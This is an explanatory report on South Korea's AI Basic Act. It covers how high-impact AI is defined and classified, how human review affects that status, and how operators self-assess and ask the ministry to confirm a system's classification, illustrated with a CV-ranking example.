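# High-impact AI and human oversight duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act

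## The Act, its rules and its basic terms

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a national law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. It gives the government a legal basis for supporting the AI industry and puts duties on companies that supply AI. High-impact AI is the Act's term for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, for instance in a nuclear plant or in a bank's decision on a loan. Companies that supply these systems must also manage the risks, tell users that AI is in use, prepare to explain its results and have people supervise it.

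The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it became law on 21 January 2025. The Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Some websites wrongly give August 2026 as the starting date. The European Union adopted its own AI Act in 2024 but has been phasing in the duties. The Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, therefore describes the Korean law as the first AI law covering all sectors to apply in full.

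The Act is called both a "basic act" and a "framework act" in English because the Korean word *gibonbeop* can mean either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the title as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, and Park calls the law the "AI Framework Act".

### Promotion, regulation and three regulated groups

Article 1 sets two aims, protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness, and the rest of the Act reflects both. The official English text (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) has seventeen articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, covering areas such as training data, start-ups, data centres and help for small firms. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten articles. Four cover ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees, government policy and support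 for certification, and the other six, Articles 31 to 36, set out the duties of companies.

Those duties attach mainly to three groups of AI:

- **High-impact AI** is, in CSET's translation, AI with "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights", used in one of ten listed areas or in any area that a presidential decree adds. Both halves of the definition have to hold.
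- **Generative AI** produces text, images, sound or video by imitating the structure and characteristics of the data that went into it. Companies must tell users about it and label what it makes.
- **Very large models** are those whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The International Trade Administration lists two further criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on basic rights. Companies that build such models must assess and reduce their risks.

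An AI system can be both high-impact and generative. A chatbot that interviews job applicants may be both, and its supplier then has both sets of duties. The rest of this report covers only high-impact AI. Articles 33, 34 and 35 apply only to this group. Article 33 covers how a company finds out whether its system is high-impact, Article 34 sets out the company's main duties, and Article 35 covers the assessment of the system's effects on people's basic rights. Article 31, on notifying users, applies to both high-impact and generative AI.

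### Operator, user and affected person

The Act places its duties on the "AI business operator", or operator for short. An operator is a company, individual or public body that does business connected with AI as a developer or a deployer. A developer develops AI and provides it to others, while a deployer offers products or services that use a developer's AI. A user is a person or organisation that receives the AI product or service. An affected person is anyone whose life, physical safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects, whether or not they use it.

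Hiring can involve all of them. Suppose a software company builds a model that reads CVs and scores them. A recruitment firm licenses the model and sells it as an online screening service. A car parts manufacturer subscribes and uses the scores to decide whom to interview, and one applicant never hears back.

| In the example | Term under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software company that builds the scoring model | Developer (an operator) |
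| Recruitment firm that sells the screening service | Deployer (an operator) |
| Car-parts manufacturer that subscribes to it | User |
| Job applicant | Affected person |

The manufacturer's line of business makes no difference here. A lawyer's column for the news site iNews24, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, uses much the same case to explain that a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI is in the hiring area, because what counts is the area in which someone uses the AI.

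"Deployer" has a different meaning in the EU AI Act, where it covers anyone who uses an AI system in the course of their own work. In this example, that would be the manufacturer. The Korean deployer is one step further up the supply chain and sells a service to others. The Korean "user" is often a business rather than a consumer.

The applicant has the most to lose from a bad score and is the only one of the four with no contract for the AI. On Park's reading, operators owe most of the duties to users, and only the impact assessment is there to protect affected persons. The roles are also harder to separate when one company both builds and uses the AI. At a Seoul seminar in November 2026, a lawyer warned that a lender using its own loan-scoring AI in-house might argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). She did not endorse that argument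 and wanted clearer wording to rule it out.

### Where the approach came from

The idea of imposing a common set of duties on high-stakes uses of AI across all sectors came from the European Union. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, with a central category of "high-risk" systems. Korean drafts also used "high-risk" until the term changed to "high-impact" during parliamentary work in late 2024. Park traces the new term to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill lapsed when the Canadian parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, fifteen days before the Korean Act became law.

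A national AI strategy put the Act on the official agenda in December 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which now enforces it, had one of its agencies draft it. Lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 National Assembly. A subcommittee merged them in February 2023, but the merged bill stalled and died with that Assembly. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission had objected above all to its declaration that the state should allow AI first and regulate it later. Lawmakers introduced nineteen more bills in the next Assembly, and a committee merged these in November 2024 without the declaration. In December, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee wanted to pass the merged bill first and repair it afterwards, letting it go ahead "with the passenger doors open", in Park's translation. Several disputes covered in later sections stem from wording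 that lawmakers put off settling.

The Act is less strict than the EU AI Act, on which it was modelled. It bans no uses of AI, though civic groups had asked for bans, and its fines are far smaller. It also has a single category of operator, whereas the EU gives different duties to companies that provide a system and those that use it. The ministry says it follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" because the Act is mainly meant to help the industry grow.

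Park's explanation is more political. He says the ministry wanted a law quickly, chiefly as a legal basis for industrial support, and its officials hinted in private that they had to include regulation to win over civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Combining promotion and regulation in one bill gave each side something. After the Act passed, the case for light duties grew stronger. The government wanted to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, companies complained of overlapping rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed delaying its high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. The ministry used the more detailed rules under the Act to narrow who has the duties, without asking the National Assembly to soften the Act itself. It did this partly by treating businesses that use someone else's AI as users in need of protection.

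Park is a scholar who also took part in the policymaking he describes. He advised the ministry against the European model in 2021, and a subcommittee he chaired wrote the prototype for a later government plan to amend the Act. The dates and votes in his account rest on public records. His claim that the ministry chose a law for all sectors partly to expand its own authority is an interpretation, and he has a stake in the matter, though the private hints he reports would fit it. The Human Rights Commission, by contrast, pressed for stronger regulation throughout. In September 2025 it warned against postponing the Act's regulatory provisions, and that December it asked for stronger rights protection in the draft decree.

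### Which rules bind, and which are in force

Much of what a company needs to know is in documents other than the Act. Article 34, for example, requires operators of high-impact AI to draw up and run a risk management plan "in accordance with Presidential Decree", and leaves the detail to those documents. The rules come in four layers, which differ a good deal in legal force.

| Layer | Who makes it | Does it bind operators? | Status in early December 2026 |
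|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | National Assembly | Yes | In force since 22 January 2026; later amendments in force since 21 July 2026 |
| Enforcement Decree | The President, on the ministry's draft | Yes | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Operator-duties notice | The ministry | No; once adopted, the ministry may recommend that operators follow it | Draft since March 2026 |
| Guidelines | The ministry | No | Available since 22 January 2026; the ministry is revising those on high-impact AI |

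The ministry first released drafts of the Decree, notices and guidelines on 17 September 2025, then put a formal draft Decree out for comment in November. The final Decree is dated 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect, and the guidelines came out the day after. Because the ministry changed the text between versions, anything written about "the Korean rules" in the autumn of 2025 describes a draft and may not match the Decree in force.

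The ministry published the operator-duties notice for comment in March 2026. It is meant to spell out how operators carry out Article 34. On 29 October, Busan Ilbo reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that the ministry had still not adopted it, nor a separate notice on the safety of very large models that had been out for comment since July. No report of its adoption had appeared by early December. The Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, has asked the ministry to hurry because companies cannot tell exactly what to prepare. The complaint is fair in that operators lack the ministry's settled view of how to comply, but Article 34 and the Decree already bind them.

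Even a finished notice would rank below the Decree. Article 34 lets the ministry set out details in a notice and recommend that operators follow them, which is weaker than an order. The guidelines are weaker still, and a company does not break a rule merely by departing from one. Ignoring them would still be unwise, because the ministry that wrote them also enforces the Act and answers companies' questions about whether a system is high-impact.

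How much to leave to these softer layers is unsettled. The Act's test for high-impact AI depends on whether an effect is "significant", and most of the help in applying that word is in the guidelines. A Hanyang University law professor, quoted in September in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), pointed out that people can reasonably judge significance differently. He would put the criteria in the Act or a binding decree so that companies can predict how the test will apply. Of the 461 online enquiries the ministry's help desk received up to September, 117 were about whether a system was high-impact, second only to the 212 about transparency. This is some evidence that the test is hard to apply, but the enquiries come only from those who choose to ask, so the figures are a poor measure of how many companies are confused.

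The amendments have not helped with this. The National Assembly passed them on 30 December 2025, before the original Act had even taken effect. Some parts applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) confirmed on the day. They belong to the promotional side of the law. The law firm bulletin Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) sets out the five main changes that the ministry drafted for the Decree to match:

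- a wider definition of people who have trouble getting access to AI;
- a way for public bodies to identify AI products to consider first when buying;
- help with the cost of AI services;
- venture funding for start-ups;
- conditions for setting up AI research institutes.

None of the five concerns high-impact AI.

Changes that would matter more for high-impact AI are still proposals. Under a government action plan finalised in February 2026, the ministry is to amend the Act and its detailed rules. Lawmakers also introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would extend high-impact AI to systems that heavily influence how employers assign work and manage staff. The guidelines will probably change first. The ministry has begun revising those on classification and operators' duties, and 서울신문's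 *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) gives its target as January 2027, or the first half of that year at the latest. The ministry's grace period could also end around January 2027 at the earliest. During that period it is holding back most investigations and fines, but operators already have to comply.

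## Which AI systems count as high-impact

To apply the definition in Article 2(4) of the Act, a company has to know which areas the Act lists and when an effect counts as significant. To judge significance, companies depend mostly on the ministry's non-binding classification guideline. The ministry revised the guideline on 29 January 2026, a week after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026).

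### The ten areas

The table follows the order of the Act and is based on CSET's translation. The examples are unofficial, and each would count as high-impact only if it also passed the test of gravity.

| Area | Law it refers to | A system that would fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Energy Act | Software that balances supply and demand on the power grid |
| Production of drinking water | Drinking Water Management Act | A model that sets chemical doses at a treatment works |
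| Systems for providing and using health care | Framework Act on Health and Medical Services | A tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency |
| Development and use of medical devices | Medical Devices Act; Digital Medical Products Act | Software that looks for tumours in scans |
| Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | Act on Nuclear Facility Physical Protection and Radiological Emergencies | A system that detects faults in reactor cooling |
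| Analysis of biometric information for criminal investigation or arrest | None | Face matching between street cameras and police photographs |
| Judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments | None | A tool that scores loan applicants |
| Major operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems | Traffic Safety Act | A self-driving taxi |
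| Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking eligibility or collecting charges for public services | Act on the Operation of Public Institutions | A system that selects welfare recipients |
| Assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school | Basic Education Act | Automatic marking of school essays |

Eight of the ten areas refer to another law, which helps define their scope. For instance, Korean device law already determines which products are medical devices. The reference is less helpful for public bodies, because the cited law defines only which institutions count, not which of their decisions do.

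Some areas are narrower than they sound. Biometric analysis is listed only for criminal investigation and arrest, so face recognition at an office entrance is outside that area. The education area covers only schooling up to secondary level. It excludes software that marks university exams, although a failed degree might still count as an evaluation with a significant effect on the student's rights.

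That wording, on judgments and evaluations, makes the seventh area by far the most open-ended, because it names hiring and loan assessments only as examples. Lee Keun-woo, the lawyer who wrote the iNews24 column on the car-parts maker, considers it the broadest area in practice and thinks it could also cover staff appraisal, promotion and insurance underwriting. CSET's translation has "employment", which can mislead English readers about the area's scope. The Korean word, *chaeyong*, means recruitment, and it is unclear whether the area also covers how an employer treats existing employees.

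The list ends with a catch-all that allows a presidential decree to add any other area with a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights, without a vote in the National Assembly. The government has not used this power so far. The lawyer's checklist *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026) still lists ten areas, based on the law as of 23 August, and the changes to the Decree that the ministry drafted this year add none.

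Classification in every area depends on the work the AI does, not the industry of the company that uses it, as with the car-parts maker that screens applicants. AI that plans canteen menus does not fall within the health area just because a hospital uses it. The checklist advises companies to record a system's inputs, outputs and affected people, not just the name of the model. This is sensible, since a hospital could use the same general-purpose language model to write its newsletter and to triage emergency patients.

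### How the guideline tests gravity

Under the guideline, a company first asks whether its AI is in a listed area and then whether the effect is serious enough. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, presents this second stage as something the guideline introduced, because the Act's wording suggests to him that all AI in a listed area is high-impact. That reading is doubtful, since the definition in the Act already has both conditions. What the guideline does add is a set of factors for deciding whether an effect is significant. In Lee's column these are:

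- how many people or interests the risk reaches, and how severely;
- how often harm may occur;
- what happens if the AI malfunctions;
- how far a person really intervenes.

Companies have to weigh these together, and there is no formula for it. In its September 2025 draft, the ministry encouraged them to use measurements and indicators but not to rely on those alone (Bae, Kim & Lee, *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)*, 2025). It told companies to look at how essential the threatened right is and how much the AI raises the risk to it.

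The same draft also included a system's "positive effects and social acceptability" in its test of gravity. This is odd because the Act's definition concerns the harm a system could do, and a diagnostic tool that saves many patients can still endanger the few it misdiagnoses. The benefits are a good reason to allow such a tool, but its supplier should still have to manage the risk.

The guideline also varies the criteria by sector, which matters more in practice than the general list. For judgments about individuals, such as hiring and lending, the extra criteria are, according to Eichen, whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision causes a major change in someone's rights, and whether the person can recover from the harm. Software that refuses loans and software that refuses operations can therefore be classified differently even if both make mistakes at the same rate.

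### A spelling corrector and a ranking tool

Lee illustrates the test with two hiring tools, one that corrects typing errors in CVs and one that scores and ranks applicants. Suppose the car-parts manufacturer buys both and receives 1,000 applications for a job, but can interview only 20 applicants.

At the first stage, the ranking tool is plainly in the hiring area because it evaluates people for a job. The corrector fits less well, and a strict reader could exclude it at this stage because fixing a spelling mistake is not a judgment about anyone. Lee includes both tools at the first stage and separates them at the second. The result is the same either way, but the choice arises because the two stages overlap in this area. The Act's description of the seventh area already requires a "significant impact" before the company applies the general test.

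The second stage might look like this. The entries apply the guideline's factors to the example and are not taken from the guideline.

| Factor | Spelling corrector | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All 1,000 applications, but only their spelling | All 1,000 applicants and their chance of an interview |
| Severity | A changed word | A lost job opportunity |
| Frequency | Frequent small mistakes | A bias in the scores returns with every vacancy |
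| Malfunction | An odd sentence that a recruiter can notice | Good candidates near the bottom of a list, where nobody looks |
| Human involvement | The recruiter still reads and judges the application | Depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking |
| Recovery | Easy | Hard once someone else has the job |

According to Lee, the corrector only helps a person judge, while the ranking tool in effect decides who is eliminated. The corrector is therefore not high-impact. The ranking tool probably is, though the human involvement could change that.

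A small change of use could also make the corrector high-impact. If the manufacturer had it count the errors in each CV and reject everyone with more than five, the software would be evaluating applicants. The manufacturer would then have to classify it again, even if the supplier had not changed the code.

### Health, transport and nuclear plants

Medical devices have their own rule. Eichen reports that a device's high-impact status depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act, not on human oversight. If a tumour-detection program's classification makes it high-impact, a hospital cannot change that by having a radiologist sign every result. This rule is more predictable than the test for hiring, because the manufacturer already has to know its device's classification for other reasons.

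Research tools are harder to classify. A model that hospital researchers use to look for patterns in ten-year-old scans changes nobody's treatment, so it should fail the test of gravity even if it is in a listed area. If doctors later used the same model to choose treatments, it could easily pass. The medical device area covers both development and use, so an AI tool that helps engineers design a heart monitor is in a listed area before any patient wears the monitor. Only the test of gravity can exclude it.

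For transport, the standard example is a self-driving vehicle at Level 4 or above, which Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect* describes as a system that needs no human intervention. The levels come from an international scale that runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car can handle its permitted routes and conditions without a driver ready to take over.

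Setting the example at Level 4 implies that ordinary driver assistance is outside the class, because a person is still driving. It does not settle Level 3, where the person only has to be ready to take over. Excluding driver assistance is also harder to justify than it looks. A failure at 100 km/h is just as deadly at Level 2 as at Level 4, so the two are equal on severity and malfunction, and the case for exclusion depends entirely on the driver's ability to step in. A driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car has missed a lorry, while a recruiter can take ten minutes over a doubtful application.

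The severity of potential harm at a nuclear plant is rarely in doubt, so whether an AI system counts as high-impact usually depends on what it does there. Software that adjusts a reactor's cooling without an operator's approval would very likely count. A program that drafts the minutes of maintenance meetings probably would not, because it does not manage or operate anything. Systems between these two are harder to classify, such as one that recommends which pumps engineers should inspect first. Engineers make the decision, but if they come to trust the recommendations, a fault the system misses may go unexamined for months.

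The ministry evidently does not consider these examples final. Its revision of the guidelines is meant to reduce confusion, particularly in medicine and transport, 서울신문 reported.

### When a person makes the final decision

Much of the disagreement about high-impact AI is over whether a system should count if it only advises and a human decides. When the Act took effect, Bizhankook reported that one camp wanted to limit the class to AI that makes the final decision without any human involvement, as in fully autonomous driving. The other wanted to include every algorithm that could infringe basic rights.

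Neither reading fits the Act well. People formally sign off most hiring, lending and welfare decisions, so the narrower reading would exclude almost all AI systems in two areas that the National Assembly deliberately listed. The wider reading gives no effect to the word "significantly".

According to Eichen, the guideline generally does not treat a system as high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. A system is more likely to be high-impact if the review is a formality or the decision effectively rests on the AI's output. He adds that human review is one factor among several and does not count in every sector.

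In the hiring example, suppose that a recruiter with the authority to decide reads the 50 applications with the highest scores, considers each carefully and picks 20 people to interview. A human chose those 20, but the AI made the final decision on the 950 applicants whom no human considered, and they are the people the ranking could harm. A company that wants to rely on human review should therefore check what happens to the people at the bottom of the list as well as those at the top.

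Lee warns that having a person sign off is unlikely to help the company if that person copies the AI's ranking. A process that offers only an approve button may even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the human involvement was a formality.

There are many cases between copying the AI's ranking and ignoring it. 김 reported that Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the problem of in-house lending AI at the November seminar, said that when staff consult an AI score, it is necessary to establish how far the score influenced the result, and asked for clearer criteria for doing so. That influence is hard to measure. If a recruiter agrees with the AI 95% of the time, she may be careless, or the AI may be good. Better evidence would be whether she reads applications before she sees their scores, how long she spends on each, and what reasons she gives when she disagrees.

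Operators have to classify a system before they offer it, so they have to guess how carefully people will review its output. For example, a supplier can design a screening service for recruiters who review each result carefully, then sell it to a firm whose two recruiters have 20,000 applications to process and may not have time to do so.

The defence also has a legal weakness, because the guideline treats human involvement as a factor but the Act's definition does not mention it. A company can reasonably argue that real review lowers the AI's "potential" to affect anyone. An opponent can answer that this potential includes what the system does when the reviewer is tired. The guideline would not bind a court deciding between these arguments, nor would the ministry's response if the company had asked it to confirm the classification.

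Even so, firms have an incentive to add a reviewer. A system outside the class needs none of the plans and records that Article 34 requires, and an employee who clicks "approve" costs less than those. The company also makes the first assessment, so a nominal reviewer may go unnoticed until someone complains or the ministry investigates. Lee is right that the record would be incriminating, but that deters only companies that expect someone to look at it.

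The incentive will lead some companies to add real reviewers, which will help applicants. But a company that leaves the high-impact class also escapes duties that real review does not replace, including telling users that high-impact AI is in use, preparing an explanation of the results, and keeping documents.

Human involvement can take a system out of the high-impact class, but the human supervision that Article 34 requires for high-impact AI does not necessarily do so. For example, a control room can supervise a fleet of self-driving taxis and stop them in an emergency without approving each turn. This supervision satisfies a duty under Article 34, but the AI still makes the decisions, so the taxis remain high-impact.

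The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is stricter on this point. It also exempts some systems in its listed areas, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, and the spelling corrector would probably qualify. But it always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics profiles them, so it would be high-risk even if a careful recruiter reviewed its rankings.

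Korean public bodies may soon test the guideline's approach. New ethics standards for the public sector leave final responsibility and control with people when AI helps to select welfare recipients or decide on permits, 이데일리 reported on 1 October 2026. The standards call for officials to be able to review the AI's judgments and intervene, and for a way to compensate people harmed by errors. If an agency follows them in earnest, its system could stop counting as high-impact under the guideline. That would be awkward because the public sector is one of the few areas where the people affected usually cannot go to a competitor.

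### Disputed edges

Most borderline cases come from the open wording of the seventh area. Insurance is one example. Lee thinks underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone, could be covered, and it does resemble a loan assessment. Kang raised premium setting, which is less clear. Doubling a person's premium is not the same as refusing cover, but if the person can't afford it, the practical difference is small. A 2% change would be hard to call a major change in anyone's rights.

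Kang's other financial example was AI that buys and sells shares automatically. It can cost a customer a lot of money, so the effect may well be serious. The first stage is harder to meet, because a decision to sell a share is a judgment about the share, not an evaluation of the customer like a credit score. A tool that first decides which customers are suitable for risky investments would be closer to the examples in the Act.

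Kang did not argue that all such services should be high-impact. According to 김, she wanted the law to specify the covered tasks so that companies can predict whether a service qualifies. Meanwhile, she said, some companies are considering an internal "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact. That is prudent, but the category is voluntary, so customers have nothing to rely on if a company drops it.

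The Act lists medical devices and health care but does not name drug development. An AI model that searches for promising molecules appears to fall clearly outside the high-impact category under the two-stage test, because any drug it finds would need several years of work and many human tests before reaching patients. A system that sets doses for volunteers in a clinical trial affects people much more directly, and it would be hard to argue that its effect on physical safety is not significant. It is unclear whether a trial counts as providing health care, so a published example would help companies.

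The most concrete proposal concerns personnel decisions after hiring. In summer 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the small left-wing Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers introduced a bill that would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly affects decisions on job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. 안 reports that the sponsors worry about excessive control of workers and threats to job security and working conditions. By 7 August, seven of the nine bills introduced that summer to amend the Act had gone to the science and technology committee, and two were out for public comment.

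If Lee is right about the seventh area's reach, the bill might only confirm that the area already covers appraisal and promotion. Work allocation would be a bigger change. When software assigns short trips to one courier and long trips to another, a single assignment is not much like a refused loan, but a year of assignments can determine what each courier earns. The bill also covers people who provide labour without being employees, which matters for couriers and drivers who get their work through an app, since they may never have been hired in the ordinary sense.

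The bill would keep the second stage, which requires a significant effect on the decision. A manager who approves the software's rota each week could therefore raise the same defence as a recruiter who approves its ranking. If lawmakers want the new area to apply widely, they will also have to address that defence.

### Complaints about the definition

Civil society groups say the definition is too narrow. A report on AI in Korea by APC (2025), an international network of digital-rights groups, lists the narrow scope of high-impact AI among the main criticisms of the Act, along with its lack of prohibited uses and weak remedies for affected people. Commenting on the draft Decree in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, contrasted the Act with the EU's bans on uses such as emotion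 recognition in workplaces and schools.

Both criticisms apply to emotion recognition, which the Korean Act neither bans nor includes in its list of areas. A system that an employer used to monitor the mood of its staff would count as high-impact only if the results fed into a judgment that significantly affected their rights, and only if the seventh area covers more than recruitment. A use that Europe forbids could therefore fall outside Korea's high-impact duties.

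The ministry responds that the law is deliberately light. Kim Kyung-man, head of its AI policy bureau, called it "a minimal regulation that does not stifle innovation," according to Bizhankook. Defenders can add that the catch-all lets the government extend the list quickly if a new danger appears. This is a fair reply to the charge that the list is closed, but it is less convincing while the government has not added any areas. The ten existing areas already cover much of what people worry about, and the guideline's treatment of human review probably excludes more systems from the high-impact class than any gap in the list does.

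Kim Seong-won, a conservative lawmaker, also considers the Act too narrow, but for a different reason. 안 reports that his bill of 3 August would let the state designate and manage "high-risk" AI models that threaten national security or public safety. A list of areas is poorly suited to identifying such models, because a model that helps attackers break into computer systems is dangerous even if it isn't used in a hospital, bank or school. The bill would add a separate category and leave the definition of high-impact AI unchanged.

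Companies and their lawyers more often complain that the definition is too vague. CCIA (2025), a US lobby group for technology companies, named the scope of high-impact AI as one of its serious concerns about the draft Decree. Kang made much the same criticism a year later, and the Hanyang professor's call for binding criteria comes from the same worry. The complaint is stronger than it would be about a minor rule, because a company that misjudges whether its system is high-impact gets all the duties in Article 34 wrong.

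Companies and lawyers still disagree about which systems count as high-impact in the most contested areas, such as insurance pricing and staff management. The ministry provides sector examples and a help desk, and a revision of the guidelines is coming. There are good reasons for some vagueness, since a precise list of products would be out of date within a year or two and suppliers could design around it, but these reasons only support a flexible standard with many worked examples.

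Clearer criteria would help the companies that want certainty and, if the ministry draws them fairly broadly, the people who want more protection. When the test is unclear and companies apply it to their own products, they will tend to classify doubtful cases as not high-impact, especially when compliance is expensive. Adding areas without clarifying the test would help less, because each new area would raise the same dispute about who really made the decision.

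## How an operator checks its system and asks the ministry to confirm

Under Article 33 of the Act, an operator must review whether its system is high-impact before offering the AI product or service. If the operator is unsure, it may ask the ministry to confirm. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the article's title as "Confirmation of high-impact AI", but requesting confirmation is optional.

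The ministry began accepting requests for confirmation online when the Act took effect. According to Lee's iNews24 column, the ministry instructs operators to assess for themselves first whether their system is high-impact, and to ask only if they still need confirmation.

### What the review should record

Article 34 requires a company to keep records if it finds its system to be high-impact, but a company that reaches the opposite conclusion may have none. Lee says companies often fail to document that conclusion. He advises them to write down which system they reviewed, which listed areas they compared it with, and why they judged its effect not to be significant. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* adds to this list how often harm may occur and how people use the output in actual decisions.

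For the spelling corrector in the hiring example, the supplier's record might contain these invented entries:

- **System:** CV spelling corrector, version 3, for employers and recruitment firms
- **Area:** hiring
- **Effect:** changes spelling only, gives no score and rejects nobody
- **Use:** recruiters see the original text next to the corrected text
- **Conclusion:** not high-impact
- **Condition:** customers may not screen applicants by their number of errors
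- **Next review:** after any major update, or if a customer asks for error counts
- **Reviewer and date**

The condition is the most important entry, because the conclusion depends on it. Anguk Law Office, a Korean firm, included one in a sample review it published for a fictitious company in July 2026. The company's product drafts replies for customer-support staff, and the firm rates it as unlikely to be high-impact. But the firm tells the company to check that operating restrictions keep the product out of important decisions on hiring, finance and health. Without that check, the company would be guessing how its customers use the product.

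A missing record may cause no trouble at first, since skipping the review is not among the breaches that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists as leading to an investigation or a fine. But if the ministry later decides that the system was high-impact all along, the company has probably also failed to notify users and carry out its Article 34 duties. Lee points out that without a record the company cannot prove that it did a review, so it would struggle to show that it made an honest mistake. A note written after a complaint arrives would not be very convincing.

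The Act requires the review before the operator offers the product, but leaving it until the last week before launch is risky. A supplier that discovers just before launch that its ranking tool is high-impact has to delay the product or sell it without the required plans. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the problem of in-house lending AI, told the November seminar that companies should check risks from the planning stage, 김 reported. She also said that they should not put off risk management because the criteria are unclear.

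An operator may also need to repeat the review after an update, because an update can change a system's classification, for example if the spelling corrector gains a button that rates each applicant's writing. At the same seminar, in a discussion of who should pay for accidents, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, said that a model with no fault when supplied can develop one through later training or updates.

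Companies that buy their AI have a further difficulty, because the developer holds much of the evidence. Lee suggests that they secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the documents behind it. This is good advice for the recruitment firm in the hiring example, which can describe how its customers use the scores but probably knows little about the data that went into the model.

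### Requesting confirmation

Only operators can request confirmation, so the software company or the recruitment firm could ask about the ranking tool, but the car-parts manufacturer and the rejected applicant could not. The applicant can complain to the ministry about a suspected breach, but that is a separate procedure and does not guarantee a ruling on the system. Foreign companies above a size threshold must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include requesting confirmation, according to Shin & Kim.

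The operator files online and attaches documents that include an outline of the product or service and an overview of the training data. The September 2025 draft of the Decree, which CCIA reproduced with its own proposed changes, told the ministry to consider:

- whether the AI is for use in a listed area;
- the impact, severity and frequency of the risks to life, physical safety and basic rights, and the particular features of the area;
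- the result of the operator's own review;
- the advice of an expert committee, if the ministry consulted it;
- other data that the ministry prescribes.

The operator's own review is therefore part of the evidence, which is another reason to write it carefully. The draft list omits human involvement, although it is a factor in the guideline's gravity test. An operator whose argument depends on a recruiter's careful reading should describe that reading in its request rather than wait for the ministry to ask.

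Under the draft, the ministry could choose whether to consult the expert committee on a first request. If the operator disagreed with the answer and asked for a second review, the ministry had to consult the committee before replying again. This is a useful safeguard because otherwise the same officials might just reread the same file. The committee only advises the ministry, which still makes the decision.

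The table applies the draft time limits, counted in calendar days, to a company that files on 1 March. The provision for a second review comes from the September draft.

| Step | Time limit in the draft | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry replies | 30 days from the request | 31 March |
| Ministry replies after an extension | Up to 30 more days | 30 April |
| Operator asks for a second look | 10 days from the reply | 10 May |
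| Ministry replies again | 30 days from the second request | 9 June |

The whole process could therefore take 100 days. The Ministry of Science and ICT's November 2025 *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* kept the 30-day limit and allowed one extension, for which the ministry had to give written reasons.

MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reported that the confirmation procedure was one of five issues that drew the most public comment on that draft. Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025) reported that the ministry nevertheless said in late December that it would finalise the Decree largely as drafted. DLA Piper confirms that the Decree in force sets procedures for these requests, so the limits in the table probably still apply. Lee's advice from August 2026 is less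 precise but consistent with those limits. He warns that a reply takes considerable time and that the ministry may extend the wait, and he advises companies to allow for it in their launch schedule.

CCIA wanted the ministry to shorten the wait or make it less risky. It proposed a faster track of perhaps 15 days for systems that are clearly unlikely to be high-impact. This would do little harm but would help few companies, because the ministry asks operators not to submit clear cases.

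CCIA's alternative was a safe harbour. A company that launched while waiting, on a reasonable judgment that its system was not high-impact, would face no liability if the ministry later disagreed. Companies have a fair complaint, because they cannot control how long the ministry takes. But a supplier could file a request the day before launch and then sell a ranking tool for two or three months without any of the Article 34 measures, and the applicants it ranked would bear the risk. A better compromise would protect the company from fines but not from the duties, much as the grace period does for now.

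### What the answer is worth

The September draft did not specify what legal effect the ministry's reply has. CCIA's proposed safe harbour would have covered only the period before the reply. In practice the reply matters because the ministry also enforces the Act. The ministry would find it awkward to punish a company for treating its system as not high-impact after telling the company exactly that. A company told that its system is high-impact can no longer claim to be unsure.

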